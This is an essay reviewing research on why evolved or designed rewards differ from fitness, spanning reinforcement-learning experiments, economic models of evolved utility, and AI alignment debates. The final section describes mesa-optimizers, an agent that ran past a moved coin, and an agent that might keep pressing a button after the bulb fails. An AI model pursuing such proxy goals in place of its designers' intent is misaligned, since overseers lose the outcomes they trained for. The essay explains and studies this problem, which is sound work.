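To evaluate a candidate reward function r, the experimenter simulates many lives and averages their fitness scores. For each life, the experimenter places an agent in a world drawn at random from a given set, and the agent spends its lifetime learning to maximise r. This produces a history h, a complete record of what the agent sensed and did. The fitness function F scores that history, but the agent never sees the score.

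The candidates always include a reward function based directly on fitness, such as one that gives 1 for each child and 0 otherwise. The optimal reward function therefore does at least as well as the fitness-based one. Whether it does better, and what it rewards, depends on the agent and its worlds.

### Opening empty boxes

Singh and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. Two boxes stood in two of the four corners, giving six possible worlds, and stayed there throughout the agent's life. The agent could move, open a box or eat. When the agent opened a box, the box was half-open for one step and then fully open, and any food in it escaped once it was fully open. The agent therefore had to open a closed box and eat on the next step. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

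The agents used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99. Their rewards could depend on whether they were hungry and on the state of each box, but not on their location. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions of this kind under two conditions. In one, closed boxes contained food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half.

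The table gives the best reward function for each condition. An agent counted as hungry except for one step after eating.

| Agent | Boxes | Food throughout | Food in second half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate | Both open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just ate | One open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | One half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry | Both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
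| Hungry | One open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry | Both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Eating earned the largest reward in both conditions, but opening a box also earned one. When food was available throughout, a half-open box brought a positive reward even before the agent ate. In the other condition, a half-open box brought −0.01, compared with −0.05 for a hungry agent at any other time. Although −0.01 is a reward only relative to −0.05, an agent with a fixed lifespan responds to the difference, so each opening added 0.04.

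No agent could gain fitness in the foodless half, so its actions then mattered only for what it learned from them. An agent that opened boxes for 10,000 steps learned where they were and how to get to them, so it already had most of the behaviour it needed when the food appeared. The inherited reward captured the fact that food would come from boxes in all six worlds, while the agent had to learn the route, which differed between worlds.

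The best agents ran back and forth between the two boxes and ate from both. Agents with the best fitness-based reward tended to wait beside one box until it closed. Singh and colleagues set open boxes to take ten steps to close on average, longer than the trip between them, so that running back and forth would work better. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open for longer than the best agents did, but those agents didn't take the time to eat. Like the thirst penalty in the team's earlier simulation, the reward had to be the right size.

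A potential could not have kept the agents opening boxes in the same way. Its effect on learned values would have faded during the foodless half, perhaps before the behaviour became useful. The reward for a half-open box lasted because nothing later cancelled it, so the agent gained 0.04 each time it opened a box and waited for it to close. The bicycle's reward for riding towards the goal could also be collected repeatedly, which ruined the ride by rewarding the agent for going in circles. Here, the repetition gave the agent useful practice.

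The negative rewards for hunger also made the agent explore efficiently. Its estimates started close to 0, so after it tried an action and received a small negative reward, the actions it had not yet tried looked better. The best fitness-based rewards had the same effect, giving −0.005 or −0.01 for each hungry step, while those that gave exactly 0 for hunger did much worse. Some of the values in the table therefore depend on this learner's starting estimates, and a learner with other starting estimates might do best with different values.

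The experiment shows that selection can favour a reward for something that brings no benefit for half a lifetime. However, the experimenters had already made the state of the boxes one of the few things that could trigger a reward, so the search only had to find the right reward values.

### Why a limited agent needs a different reward

Rewarding an agent for something other than fitness can make it fitter. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010), explained this by the agent's limits. An agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan would get the most fitness possible when rewarded for fitness alone. A real agent has a short life, senses only part of its surroundings and plans only so far ahead, and a different reward function can compensate for some of these limits.

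*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) reports an experiment that varied how far ahead a simulated bird could plan. The bird moved through three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The bird could see the worm, but it valued a move only if its plan reached a reward. It never needed to plan more than eight steps ahead. A bird that planned three steps ahead and was rewarded only for eating could not tell which way to go when the worm was more than three steps away, so it wandered at random.

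Sorg added a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same situation. This made the bird search the corridors systematically until it was close enough to a worm to plan the rest of the way. At short planning depths, the best combination of the two rewards did better than the reward for eating alone. From a depth of eight onwards, the bird acted perfectly with the eating reward alone, and no other reward improved its performance. Only the planning depth changed between these tests, which shows that the benefit came from compensating for the bird's limited planning.

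A potential equal to the true value would also have made a short-sighted bird act perfectly in this small world, but someone would have had to work out that value for every combination of bird and worm positions. A reward for novelty requires far less information and can work in other mazes too.

Singh and colleagues tested a harder version in which the bird could not see the worm until reaching it. The bird planned as far ahead as necessary, but it treated what it currently saw as a complete description of the world, so it kept expecting worms where it had found them before. The table gives the average number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

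| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
| Eating and actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did much worse than one that moved at random, because it got stuck waiting for food that wasn't there. The best combination had a weight of 0.989 on novelty and 0.147 on eating. The bird still had a wrong picture of its world, but the reward for novelty kept it moving.

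### A short life and the wrong food

A short life can limit an agent as much as short plans can. In another of Sorg's experiments, an agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each, or use a worm as bait to catch a fish, worth 1. Eating worms was easy to learn. To fish, the agent had to pick up a worm, carry it past the barriers to the pond without eating it, and then go back for another. Even with the most helpful reward function, learning to fish took about 12,000 steps.

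Sorg searched for the best reward function for each length of life from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, it strongly rewarded eating worms and strongly punished eating fish, although a fish was worth 25 times as much as a worm. An agent that lived this long could learn to fish but would not have enough time left to benefit, so it did better if it never started. At 26,000 steps the signs reversed, and the strong punishment for eating worms kept the agent from eating its bait on the way to the pond. Agents rewarded with the true values did not switch to fishing until life lasted about 40,000 steps.

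A reward can therefore rank two foods in the opposite order from their benefits and still produce the most fitness, so it is risky to infer what is good for an animal from what it prefers. The best reward also depended on how the agent behaved. When Sorg made agents act at random more often, they had to live longer for fishing to be worthwhile, because they were more likely to eat the bait by accident.

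Sorg also punished some agents for entering places where their predictions often failed, a penalty he compares to anxiety. These agents relied on an oversimplified model of their world, and they performed better when they avoided the places where the model was wrong, even when those places were harmless. An aversion can therefore protect an agent from its own mistakes as well as from external dangers.

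### Learning the reward function by gradient

Trying tens of thousands of reward functions one by one is practical only when they have a few adjustable values. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) introduced a faster method in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. Their program estimates how a slight change in the reward would alter the agent's choices, and how those choices would affect the result the designer wants. It then adjusts the reward a little in the direction that improves that result most quickly, called the gradient, and repeats the process during the agent's single lifetime.

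In 2020 Zeyu Zheng, Satinder Singh and colleagues applied the idea across many lifetimes, using a neural network as the reward function. Each agent began life knowing nothing and learned from the network's rewards. They then calculated how small changes in the network would have altered the agent's learning, and therefore its total lifetime score. They adjusted the network accordingly and started a new agent. As in evolution, one search shapes the rewards across lifetimes while the agent learns within each life, but calculated adjustments replace random mutations.

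One of their tasks had three objects, A, B and C, whose values changed from one life to the next. A could be very good or very bad, B was never good, and C was always at least slightly good. A new agent should therefore try A and C, keep collecting whichever turns out better, and avoid B. The learned reward function encouraged this behaviour. Its network took the agent's whole history into account, so it could reward the agent for testing an object early in life and punish it for collecting the same object later, if that object had turned out to be bad. This makes it more flexible than the four fixed weights of Kanagawa and Doya's prey.

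The researchers then changed the effects of the agent's commands, for example so that the command for left moved it right. New agents still learned well from the old reward function, because it depended on what happened to the agent and not on which command caused it. The same reward function also worked for agents with a different learning algorithm. A comparison program that had learned a way of behaving, instead of a reward, failed when the commands changed. This supports Rolls's argument that genes do better to specify goals than movements.

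The reward function carried over because the objects had kept their values. If B had become the best object, the inherited reward would presumably have gone on steering agents away from it, as the old potential did with the safer fruit. Adapting to new actions is a different ability from noticing that a goal has lost its value. In one task, two objects did swap values at regular intervals, and the learned reward made agents less committed to their current favourite shortly before each swap. But this pattern recurred in every life, so the outer search could find a reward suited to it.

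### Comparisons, written rewards and learned rules

Rachit Dubey, Tom Griffiths and Peter Dayan used the same approach in 2022 to ask why people get used to good things and compare what they have with what they might have. They rewarded simulated agents based on the benefit itself, what the agent expected and how the benefit compared with a standard. In many environments, these agents learned faster than agents rewarded for the benefit alone because dissatisfaction made them explore, but they were also less happy by the study's measure. Comparison could also do harm when it was unlimited or when many options were almost equally good.

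In 2023 Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues replaced the numerical search with a language model. They had GPT-4 write reward functions as code, trained simulated robots on them, and gave the results back to GPT-4 so that it could improve the functions. Its reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of the 29 tasks tested. Unlike natural selection, which starts with no description of the problem, this search starts from what people have already written about the tasks.

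In 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended gradient search to the learning rule. They adjusted the rule according to how well many agents performed after learning with it, and the resulting rule outperformed the best human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. The agents' rewards still came from the games' scores. An outer search can supply both a goal to learn from and an efficient way to learn, and this work shows that one can improve without a change to the other.

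### Where the fitness function comes from

In all these studies, someone decides in advance what counts as success. Hamidi and Deacon object that reinforcement learning doesn't explain where rewards come from. They argue that in artificial systems, rewards ultimately come from engineers' decisions. They credit Singh and colleagues with an evolutionary answer for animals but consider it incomplete, because selection can act only on things that already maintain and copy themselves, so it can't explain how such things came to exist. They look for that explanation in the physics of how living bodies use energy to avoid falling apart.

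Hamidi and Deacon also suggest that reward functions might compete and change within a single brain, with patterns of neural activity copying themselves and the more successful ones spreading. An animal could then revise some of its goals during its lifetime, which would weaken the distinction between inherited and learned rewards. They acknowledge that such mechanisms in the brain are hypothetical.

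The objection is fair in one respect, because the optimal reward framework explains why a reward function differs from fitness but takes the fitness function as given. In the boxes experiment, the experimenters decided that each meal added 1 to fitness. Kanagawa and Doya's simulations went further by letting births and deaths determine which rewards survived, but the experimenters still wrote the rules for both. The account of proxies still holds, because once some things reproduce more than others, agents with limited foresight can do better with a reward that differs from reproduction.

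## From 2001: economists on why evolution rewards means as well as ends

Economists use "utility" for the quantity that a person's choices tend to increase, and most take it as given. From 2001, a small group asked why selection would produce the utility that people have. If only descendants count in selection, an intelligent animal could want descendants alone and treat food, status and safety as means to that end. But people want these things for their own sake, sometimes even when that means having fewer children. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, give the example of birth rates falling as incomes rose.

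### Too few children to learn from

An animal that wanted only offspring would have to learn which acts lead to them. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that it could not do this reliably, because one individual has only a few offspring in its life. An inherited liking for food, by contrast, reflects the experience of many ancestors.

Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A brings two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, for an average of 1.67. Option B reverses the probabilities, for an average of 1.33. An agent tries each option once, commits to whichever brought more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tie. It commits to A only two-thirds of the time, so it averages 1.56 offspring. An agent born with a preference for A averages 1.67, and after 20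 generations its line would be about four times as large as the first agent's.

*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) generalized the argument. In its model, agents choose repeatedly between options with unknown odds, and what they consume as a result determines how fast they produce offspring. If they inherit a utility function that matches this link between consumption and reproduction, a simple rule of thumb leads them to the best option without any beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that succeeds whatever the odds are must behave as if it contained that utility function.

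### Inherited values and local knowledge

Natural selection can set how much a species values a food that has nourished it for thousands of generations, but if the best places to look for that food change every season, the individual has to see where it is today. Robson and Robalino compare this to a firm whose owner can't observe daily conditions and so sets the manager's pay to reward the right results. The comparison is only a way of finding the best design, since selection doesn't plan anything.

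Rayo and Robson calculate how much weight ancestral experience and current observation should each get. Suppose an animal's fitness falls with the square of the distance between the amount it chooses and the best amount. The estimate of the best amount is 10 from ancestral experience and 4 from what the animal sees today. If the ancestral estimate is three times as precise, it should get three-quarters of the weight, which makes the best choice 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5.

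The animal can reach 8.5 without knowing anything about its ancestors. It only has to inherit a dislike of amounts other than 10, which acts as a penalty of 3 × (*x* − 10)² for choosing an amount *x*. When it weighs this penalty against its own estimate of what is good for it, it settles on 8.5. The more precise the inherited information is compared with the animal's own, the larger the penalty should be.

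Rayo and Robson use this to explain why a hiker on Baffin Island worries more about polar bears than about rivers, which they consider more dangerous overall. People rarely have a good reason to approach a large carnivore, but they often have one to cross a river, so local judgement is more useful at the river. They also apply the model to the laboratory monkeys that learned to fear snakes but not flowers. That application is less convincing, because precise inherited information about snakes should have made the monkeys avoid them from the start, but they didn't do so until they saw another monkey's fear.

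### Correcting an animal's mistakes

The individuals in Rayo and Robson's model draw correct conclusions from what they see. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) asked what utility function natural selection would favour in an agent that often draws wrong conclusions.

In their model, an agent decides whether to accept an option, such as food that is risky to get. It survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it refuses. It doesn't know either number, but receives a signal about each and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. Survival has a utility of 1, and accepting adds *y*, the pleasure of eating. The agent accepts when *y* plus its estimate of *p* is larger than its estimate of *q*.

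In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the agent estimates it perfectly. The true value of *q* is always 1/3, but the agent's estimate of it is a random number between 0 and 1. The table below gives the agent's overall chance of survival for different values of *y*, calculated from these assumptions.

| Pleasure of eating (*y*) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
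| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1/6 | 51.9% |
| 1/3 | 52.5% |
| 2/3 | 51.2% |
| 1 (always eats) | 50.0% |

An agent that knew the true *q* would survive 55.6% of the time even if it took no pleasure in eating. An agent that doesn't know *q* survives less often, and pleasure makes up part of the difference by leading it to eat when it would otherwise have wrongly refused.

On average, eating raises the chance of survival by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, but the best *y* is twice that, 1/3, because a small change in *y* affects only close decisions. With *y* at 0, the agent is undecided when *p* equals its random estimate of *q*. In those cases *p* averages 1/2, which is higher than the 1/3 chance of survival without eating, so a stronger push towards eating helps. With *y* at 1/3, *p* ranges from 0 to 2/3 in the undecided cases and averages 1/3. This equals the chance of survival without eating, so a further push would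 gain nothing.

The best utility can push an agent towards an act it already overrates. Suppose the true advantage of an act is 0.1 plus half of what the agent estimates. If the agent's estimates average 0.6, it overrates the act, because the true advantage averages 0.4. But when it estimates a disadvantage of 0.2, the act breaks even, so the best *y* is +0.2. The less informative the agent's estimates are, the larger this push should be. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people can't go without blinking for more than a few seconds, however good their reasons.

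If the agent interpreted its signals correctly, the best *y* would be 0. On this account, pleasure in the means compensates for poor judgement, as extra rewards compensated for short planning horizons in the reinforcement-learning experiments. An animal that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate reward for courtship.

The argument assumes that selection cannot correct the estimates themselves. Samuelson and Swinkels grant that a single rule for all signals is unrealistic, but reply that judgement only has to be cruder than the range of situations an animal meets, and that mutations can far more easily give an animal a slightly stronger taste for carrots than a knowledge of vitamins. This is plausible for nutrition but weaker where selection has adjusted learning to particular cues, as it did in the flies that learned better from whichever cue had been reliable.

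### Why food in sight is harder to refuse

An agent may judge some situations better than others. Samuelson and Swinkels suppose that a hunter can assess the dangers of today's hunt fairly well but can't tell whether a famine is coming. His doubts about hunting are then more reliable than his doubts about eating a steak in front of him. A single value for steak can't suit both decisions, because he would go on dangerous hunts if it were high and pass up available food if it were low.

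A penalty for leaving visible food uneaten solves this. In one numerical case, the best utility function gives 1/8 for eating and −1/4 for refusing visible food. The incentive to eat is therefore 1/8 when the food is out of sight and 3/8 when it is visible. People feel the penalty as temptation, and they can put the cashews away to avoid it even when they are sure they would resist.

Samuelson and Swinkels also compare snakes with mushrooms. Suppose one crossing in 1,000 of a snake-infested swamp ends in a fatal bite and the rest are harmless. A poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is more dangerous on each occasion, but survivors learn to avoid it. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe keeps crossing and has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. Selection should therefore produce the strongest fear of dangers that give no survivable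 warning, and that fear should persist even when a person is told that a particular swamp is safe.

### How much the future counts

An inherited utility also has to weight benefits by when they arrive. Alan Rogers proposed in 1994 that selection sets these weights too. As Robson explains, Rogers considered people who can pass wealth on to their children. The children may be more fertile when they receive it, but they are only half related to their parents. In a population of constant size, a benefit one generation away then counts half as much as one today, a discount rate of about 2% a year. Robson and Balázs Szentes criticised the derivation in 2008.

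Robson and Robalino derive a discount rate from births and deaths. A parent who puts off having a child for a year may die first, and in a growing population a child born later makes up a smaller share of the total. In the simplest case, the evolved discount rate is therefore the death rate plus the population's growth rate. Human numbers can't have grown much per year on average over 1.8 million years, so the discount rate would be close to the death rate, perhaps 2%. Many estimates of people's actual discount rates are higher.

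To close the gap, they add catastrophes that kill much of a population at once. They use birth rates among the Ache, a foraging people of Paraguay, to estimate that a population in which nobody died before 45 would grow by about 5.5% a year. If actual growth was zero, deaths must have cancelled this growth. Everyday deaths of 2% a year would do so if there were also a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that killed 97% of people.

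Such catastrophes add at most one percentage point to an individual's yearly risk of death, but they reduce long-run growth by about 3.5 points, because a population that loses 97% of its members has to grow 33-fold to recover. In this model the risk of death is the same at all ages, so a parent who waits is as likely to die as a child already born. Having the child now lets its family line start multiplying sooner, at 5.5% a year, and that rate becomes the evolved discount rate.

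A disaster of this size every century or so is hard to believe. Robson and Robalino cite a 2023 study in which geneticists inferred that the population of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 a little under a million years ago. Other geneticists have disputed that inference, and one collapse would not show that collapses were frequent. A milder version, in which half the population dies about once every 20 years, gives nearly the same rate.

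Lives have since become much longer and safer. At a fixed discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit 30 years away gets 22% of the weight of one today. At a rate of 0.2%, roughly the yearly risk of death in early middle age in a rich country, it would get 94%. People with the older rate would save too little for years they are now likely to reach, and selection would take many generations to change this. But Robson and Robalino argue that selection can also favour a discount rate that adjusts to signs of danger. In that case, people who grew up in safety would already be more patient.

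A constant discount rate can't explain why people who prefer a small reward today to a larger one tomorrow often choose the larger one when both are a year away. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that extra weight on the present gives the inherited pleasure of eating more influence relative to unreliable judgement about its later effects. Nick Netzer offered another explanation in 2009. In his model, selection makes utility rise most steeply where choices are frequent and mistakes are harmful, which can set a person's short-term interests against long-term ones.

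### Why anticipated pleasure can exceed the real thing

In 1998 David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and California were about equally satisfied with their lives, although the Michigan students expected Californians to be much more satisfied. Psychologists distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which a person feels afterwards. Robson and Samuelson argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (2011) that selection could favour a difference between the two.

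The economists start from two limits on the brain. Pleasure has a maximum, and people can't reliably tell very similar amounts of it apart. A scale that covered every possible outcome would therefore distinguish poorly between the options a person has. The scale works better if it is steepest around the outcomes that are likely now, so it has to move as circumstances change.

Suppose that good choices bring an average of 10 units of fitness in each of two periods. At the start, a person expects to be happy with any total above 20. If the first period brings 14, the standard for the total rises to 24. A second period of 8 then makes the total 22, which disappoints the person even though it would have seemed a success at the start. If the first period brings only 6, the standard falls to 16. A second period of 12 then makes the total 18, which satisfies the person even though it is below the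 original standard of 20.

In the model, the person must not foresee this adjustment. If they did, a good first period would seem pointless, because it would raise the standard as much as the total. They make the choice with the highest fitness because they wrongly forecast their happiness.

Schkade and Kahneman had treated such forecasts as errors that could lead people to move for the wrong reasons. Robson and Samuelson's result concerns fitness, so it does not refute them. Someone who moves to California to be happier has still made a mistake if it doesn't make them happier.

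### Utility as activity in the brain

Many economists regard utility only as a convenient description of consistent choices. In 2024 Robson and Samuelson argued that it is also "substantive", meaning that it is measurable brain activity that drives choice. They suggested more tentatively that people feel this activity as pleasure.

Robson and Robalino rely mainly on a 2014 experiment by William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Wolfram Schultz. The researchers offered two monkeys choices between gambles and guaranteed amounts of juice to work out how much each monkey valued different amounts. They then gave the monkeys unexpected juice and recorded from dopamine cells. The cells' firing rose with the amount of juice in much the same pattern as the values inferred from the choices. This shows that the brain carries a signal resembling utility, but the match can't show that the signal causes the choices.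 The result also fits the prediction-error account, since an unexpected reward produces an error that depends on the reward's value.

If utility is a noisy physical signal, the brain has to use the signal's limited range well. Robson and Robalino describe an agent that can tell two outcomes apart only if a threshold lies between them. With one threshold at the median outcome, the agent picks the worse of two random outcomes a quarter of the time. With nine thresholds that divide outcomes into ten equally likely groups, it does so only one time in 20. The thresholds can reach these positions through a simple rule in which two neighboring thresholds move slightly closer together whenever an outcome falls between them.

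In their simulation, outcomes improved suddenly and permanently. Average utility jumped, then returned to its old level as the thresholds moved up. When rewards instead kept improving, average utility stayed above that level because the thresholds always lagged behind. Robson and Robalino suggest this is one reason employees like rising wages, even in jobs such as driving a bus between cities, where long experience seems to add little to performance.

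### Predictions that could fail

Economists already knew that people like food, fear snakes and get used to good fortune, so a model that reproduces these facts may simply have been built to fit them. The philosopher Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, argues that Robson's scenarios leave out relevant ideas from other evolutionary work that lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

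Some of the models are hard to refute. Samuelson and Swinkels expect visible temptations to have the strongest pull where people's information is poorest, but they also construct a case in which the opposite happens. A test would need an independent measure of how wrong people are in close decisions. Their claim about fear is easier to check, because researchers could compare how much people fear dangers that kill without warning with how much they fear dangers that usually make them ill first.

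The best-tested prediction is that selection should make people dislike shared risks, in which a single event decides the outcome for everyone, more than separate risks with the same odds. Robson inferred this in 1996 from the fact that a population does better in the long run if its members don't all fail in the same generation, as with the learners who outgrew a population with a fixed preference.

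Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino tested this in 2024 and found a significant difference in the predicted direction, although the participants shared the risk only with others in the laboratory. A dislike of inequality can't explain the result, since a shared risk gives everyone the same outcome. But the experiment doesn't show that the preference is inherited, because people may also learn that shared losses are worse when neighbours can't help each other.

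The account of discounting predicts that populations whose ancestors faced higher mortality should be less patient today. Robson and Robalino note that a survey of 76 countries found Swedes patient and Egyptians impatient, and ask whether Egyptians' ancestors had higher death rates than Swedes' ancestors, but they lack the historical data to answer. A proper test would also have to separate inherited differences from the effects of present income, schooling and trust in banks, which can all change how worthwhile it is to wait.

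## From 2019: evolved drives in the debate on aligning AI

Economists wanted to know why natural selection made people like food and status when selection depends only on how many descendants they leave. Aligning AI means getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Researchers who work on it warn that training a program on one objective may produce a program that pursues another, just as selection for fitness produced people who pursue other things.

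### A goal that nobody wrote down

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave this argument its best-known form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its weights so that it scores better on an objective the designers chose. This may produce only a large set of useful habits, but it may also produce a network that searches through possible plans and picks the one that best serves some goal. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training process the base optimizer. The designers write the training objective but not the mesa-optimizer's goal, which is whatever goal happened to produce high scores.

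Training compares networks by what they do, so it can't distinguish two goals that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose agents are trained to find the door in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors gets the same score as one that seeks red things, but in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the one that seeks red things goes to the furniture.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced this kind of error in 2022. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level, and then moved the coin. The agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level. When they varied the coin's position in a few percent of the training levels, the error became much less common. The experiment shows that an agent can competently pursue the wrong thing, but not that the agent was searching through plans.

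In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later. Nothing else turns the lamp on, and the designers reward the agent when it comes on. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press the button both press as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light rather than the press, but training that judges agents only by their behaviour may miss this clue. If the bulb fails, the agent that wants to press the button will keep pressing it.

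Training may even favour the proxy. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation because the outer process has already done it, which leaves the child more time to plan. Limited agents gained the same advantage from rewards other than fitness, and it requires a fairly stable link between proxy and objective. A proxy saves more calculation in a more complicated world, so they expect more pressure towards proxies in complex training environments.

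They present evolution as an illustration and as proof that such a gap can occur, but they don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny. They also say that researchers understand very little about when training produces networks that search for plans.

### Contraception as a test case

Hubinger and colleagues mention the decision not to have children as a possible case of people acting against evolution's objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI could kill everyone, gives the example more weight. He argues that human desires kept people reproducing while technology changed slowly, but that contraception and many other changes then arrived too fast for selection to respond. If he is right, the desire for sex is a case of mismatch.

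Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, disputes both halves of this. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and is not the thing selected. In his example, a breeder likes pale moths and mostly lets the pale ones in a group of 100 breed. The gene variant for paleness rises from 60% to 67.5% in one generation, because each copy of it leaves 45 copies on average, while each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. Those numbers describe the breeder's preference, but she was breeding for paleness. Similarly, selection favoured people who wanted sex, wanted children and looked after children, and people still do all three.

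Limiting family size is not new either. Earlier societies used infanticide and neglect, and foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers. Sotala therefore sees modern birth control as an old way of weighing costs, applied in new conditions. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI would keep pursuing what its training selected.

The history shows that even in the past, a desire for sex wasn't enough to produce descendants. But there is still a gap between what people want and what increases their fitness. Nancy Howell found that !Kung foragers in southern Africa had nearly five children per woman, while South Korea's rate in 2023 was about 0.7, a third of what a population needs to replace itself. Sperm donation is a clearer test than contraception because it offers a man many offspring for very little effort, yet in many countries sperm banks have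 to pay men to donate.

Sotala's argument is reassuring for AI if the trainers select for exactly what they want, because the system will then keep pursuing that. But if they select for high scores on a test, which usually go with what they want, the system may keep pursuing high scores.

### What evolution trained

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Quintin Pope (2023) argues that evolution provides roughly no evidence about how hard it is to align a machine-learning system. He divides every learning system into three levels.

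| Level | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for learning | Genome | Training code |
| Stored results of learning | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Use of those results at this moment | Activity of brain cells | Activity in the network |

Evolution adjusts the genome, and through it the learning process and the reward circuits. According to Pope, values belong mostly to a second level, what is learned from experience, which evolution barely changes and AI training adjusts directly. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he adds that everything a generation of animals has learned disappears when they die, whereas training carries a network's weights forward from each step to the next.

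Pope applies this to ice cream, one of Yudkowsky's examples. People who grow up with ice cream eat it, their inherited circuits reward the sugar and fat, and they learn to want more. They didn't first learn to eat gazelles and then wrongly extend the habit to ice cream. Pope describes ancestral and modern people as two separate training runs, with the same reward circuits in different surroundings. He concludes that designers should not reward an AI for bad actions. He admits this isn't easy, because many reward functions are themselves learned and their designers don't know exactly what they reward.

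He also points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not have tied a reward to that concept. But an AI will presumably have a concept of human values while people are still training it.

Defenders of the analogy have replied with a revised version, in which evolution corresponds to AI research as a whole, which tries many training methods and keeps the successful ones, and a human life corresponds to one training run. This version includes two possible mismatches. People don't always want what would reward them most, since many refuse drugs that they expect to enjoy, and what rewards them doesn't always raise their fitness. An AI might likewise want something other than its reward, and its reward might differ from what its designers intended. Another reply is that designers can choose an agent's experiences only until it starts working on its own.

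Pope's objection is strongest for a network whose weights stay fixed after release. Such a network can still make the red-door error, but it can't learn new tastes from reward, as people did with ice cream. Pope's version of the ice cream story is a warning about agents that keep learning after release, because a reward function written for one environment continues to train them in another and can give them new tastes there.

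Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who run a company that builds training environments for AI, object more broadly that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, supports its case with vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. On this question, the complaint is partly justified. One example from evolution can show that a gap between objective and goal is possible, but experiments like the one with the coin are needed to find out how often it appears and what reduces it.

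### Can genes refer to an idea?

Pope's view that genes don't set values directly depends on what genes can specify. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (Alex Turner, 2022) uses the fear of death as its main example. A brain has to learn the concept of death, and the cells that represent it probably differ from one person to the next. To hard-wire this fear, genes would have to connect a fear circuit to cells whose positions vary. They can connect the circuit to the senses, because the cells that carry signals from the eye are in predictable positions. A hard-wired detector for cute faces is therefore possible, but Turner doubts there is one for thoughts of death, an unfaithful partner or money already wasted.

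Turner argues that a circuit could not reliably find a concept by looking where most people form it, because people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain. A circuit that looked for the concept of a person where sighted people form it would miss it in people born blind, who would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit produced. He put the chance that genes have access to several such mental events at 8% after one discussion and later lowered it to 3%.

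The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, in *The heritability of human values* (2022), objects that evolution doesn't require genes to locate anything in a finished brain. Genes that slightly change how the brain is built spread if the resulting brain works better. He argues that Turner's reasoning would also imply that selection could not have shaped a heart or a retina.

Miller also cites behaviour genetics, which often compares identical and fraternal twins to estimate a trait's heritability, the share of the variation between people that is associated with genetic differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. A 2015 review of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 0.49. Political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable, and the heritability of many traits rises as people grow up. Miller thinks this contradicts the idea that genes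 supply a few crude rewards and people learn the rest from experience.

Heritability can't settle the dispute, because it concerns differences between people, not how a trait develops. Almost everyone is born with ten fingers, and many of those who have fewer lost them in accidents, so the number of fingers can have low heritability even though genes build the hand. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes shows in the discussion of *The heritability of human values* that high heritability is also consistent with Turner's view. If a woman's inherited rewards make authoritarian ideas appealing, she may not encounter those ideas until adulthood, so the effect of her genes will grow with age. Pope wrote in the same discussion that he expected genes to explain about half the variation in values, and that his claim was about the mechanism.

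Miller's comparison with the heart doesn't address Turner's point, since a heart forms in the same place in nearly every body and a learned concept probably doesn't. But Miller is right that selection can favour a fear even if no gene refers to the thing feared, as long as development reliably produces the fear.

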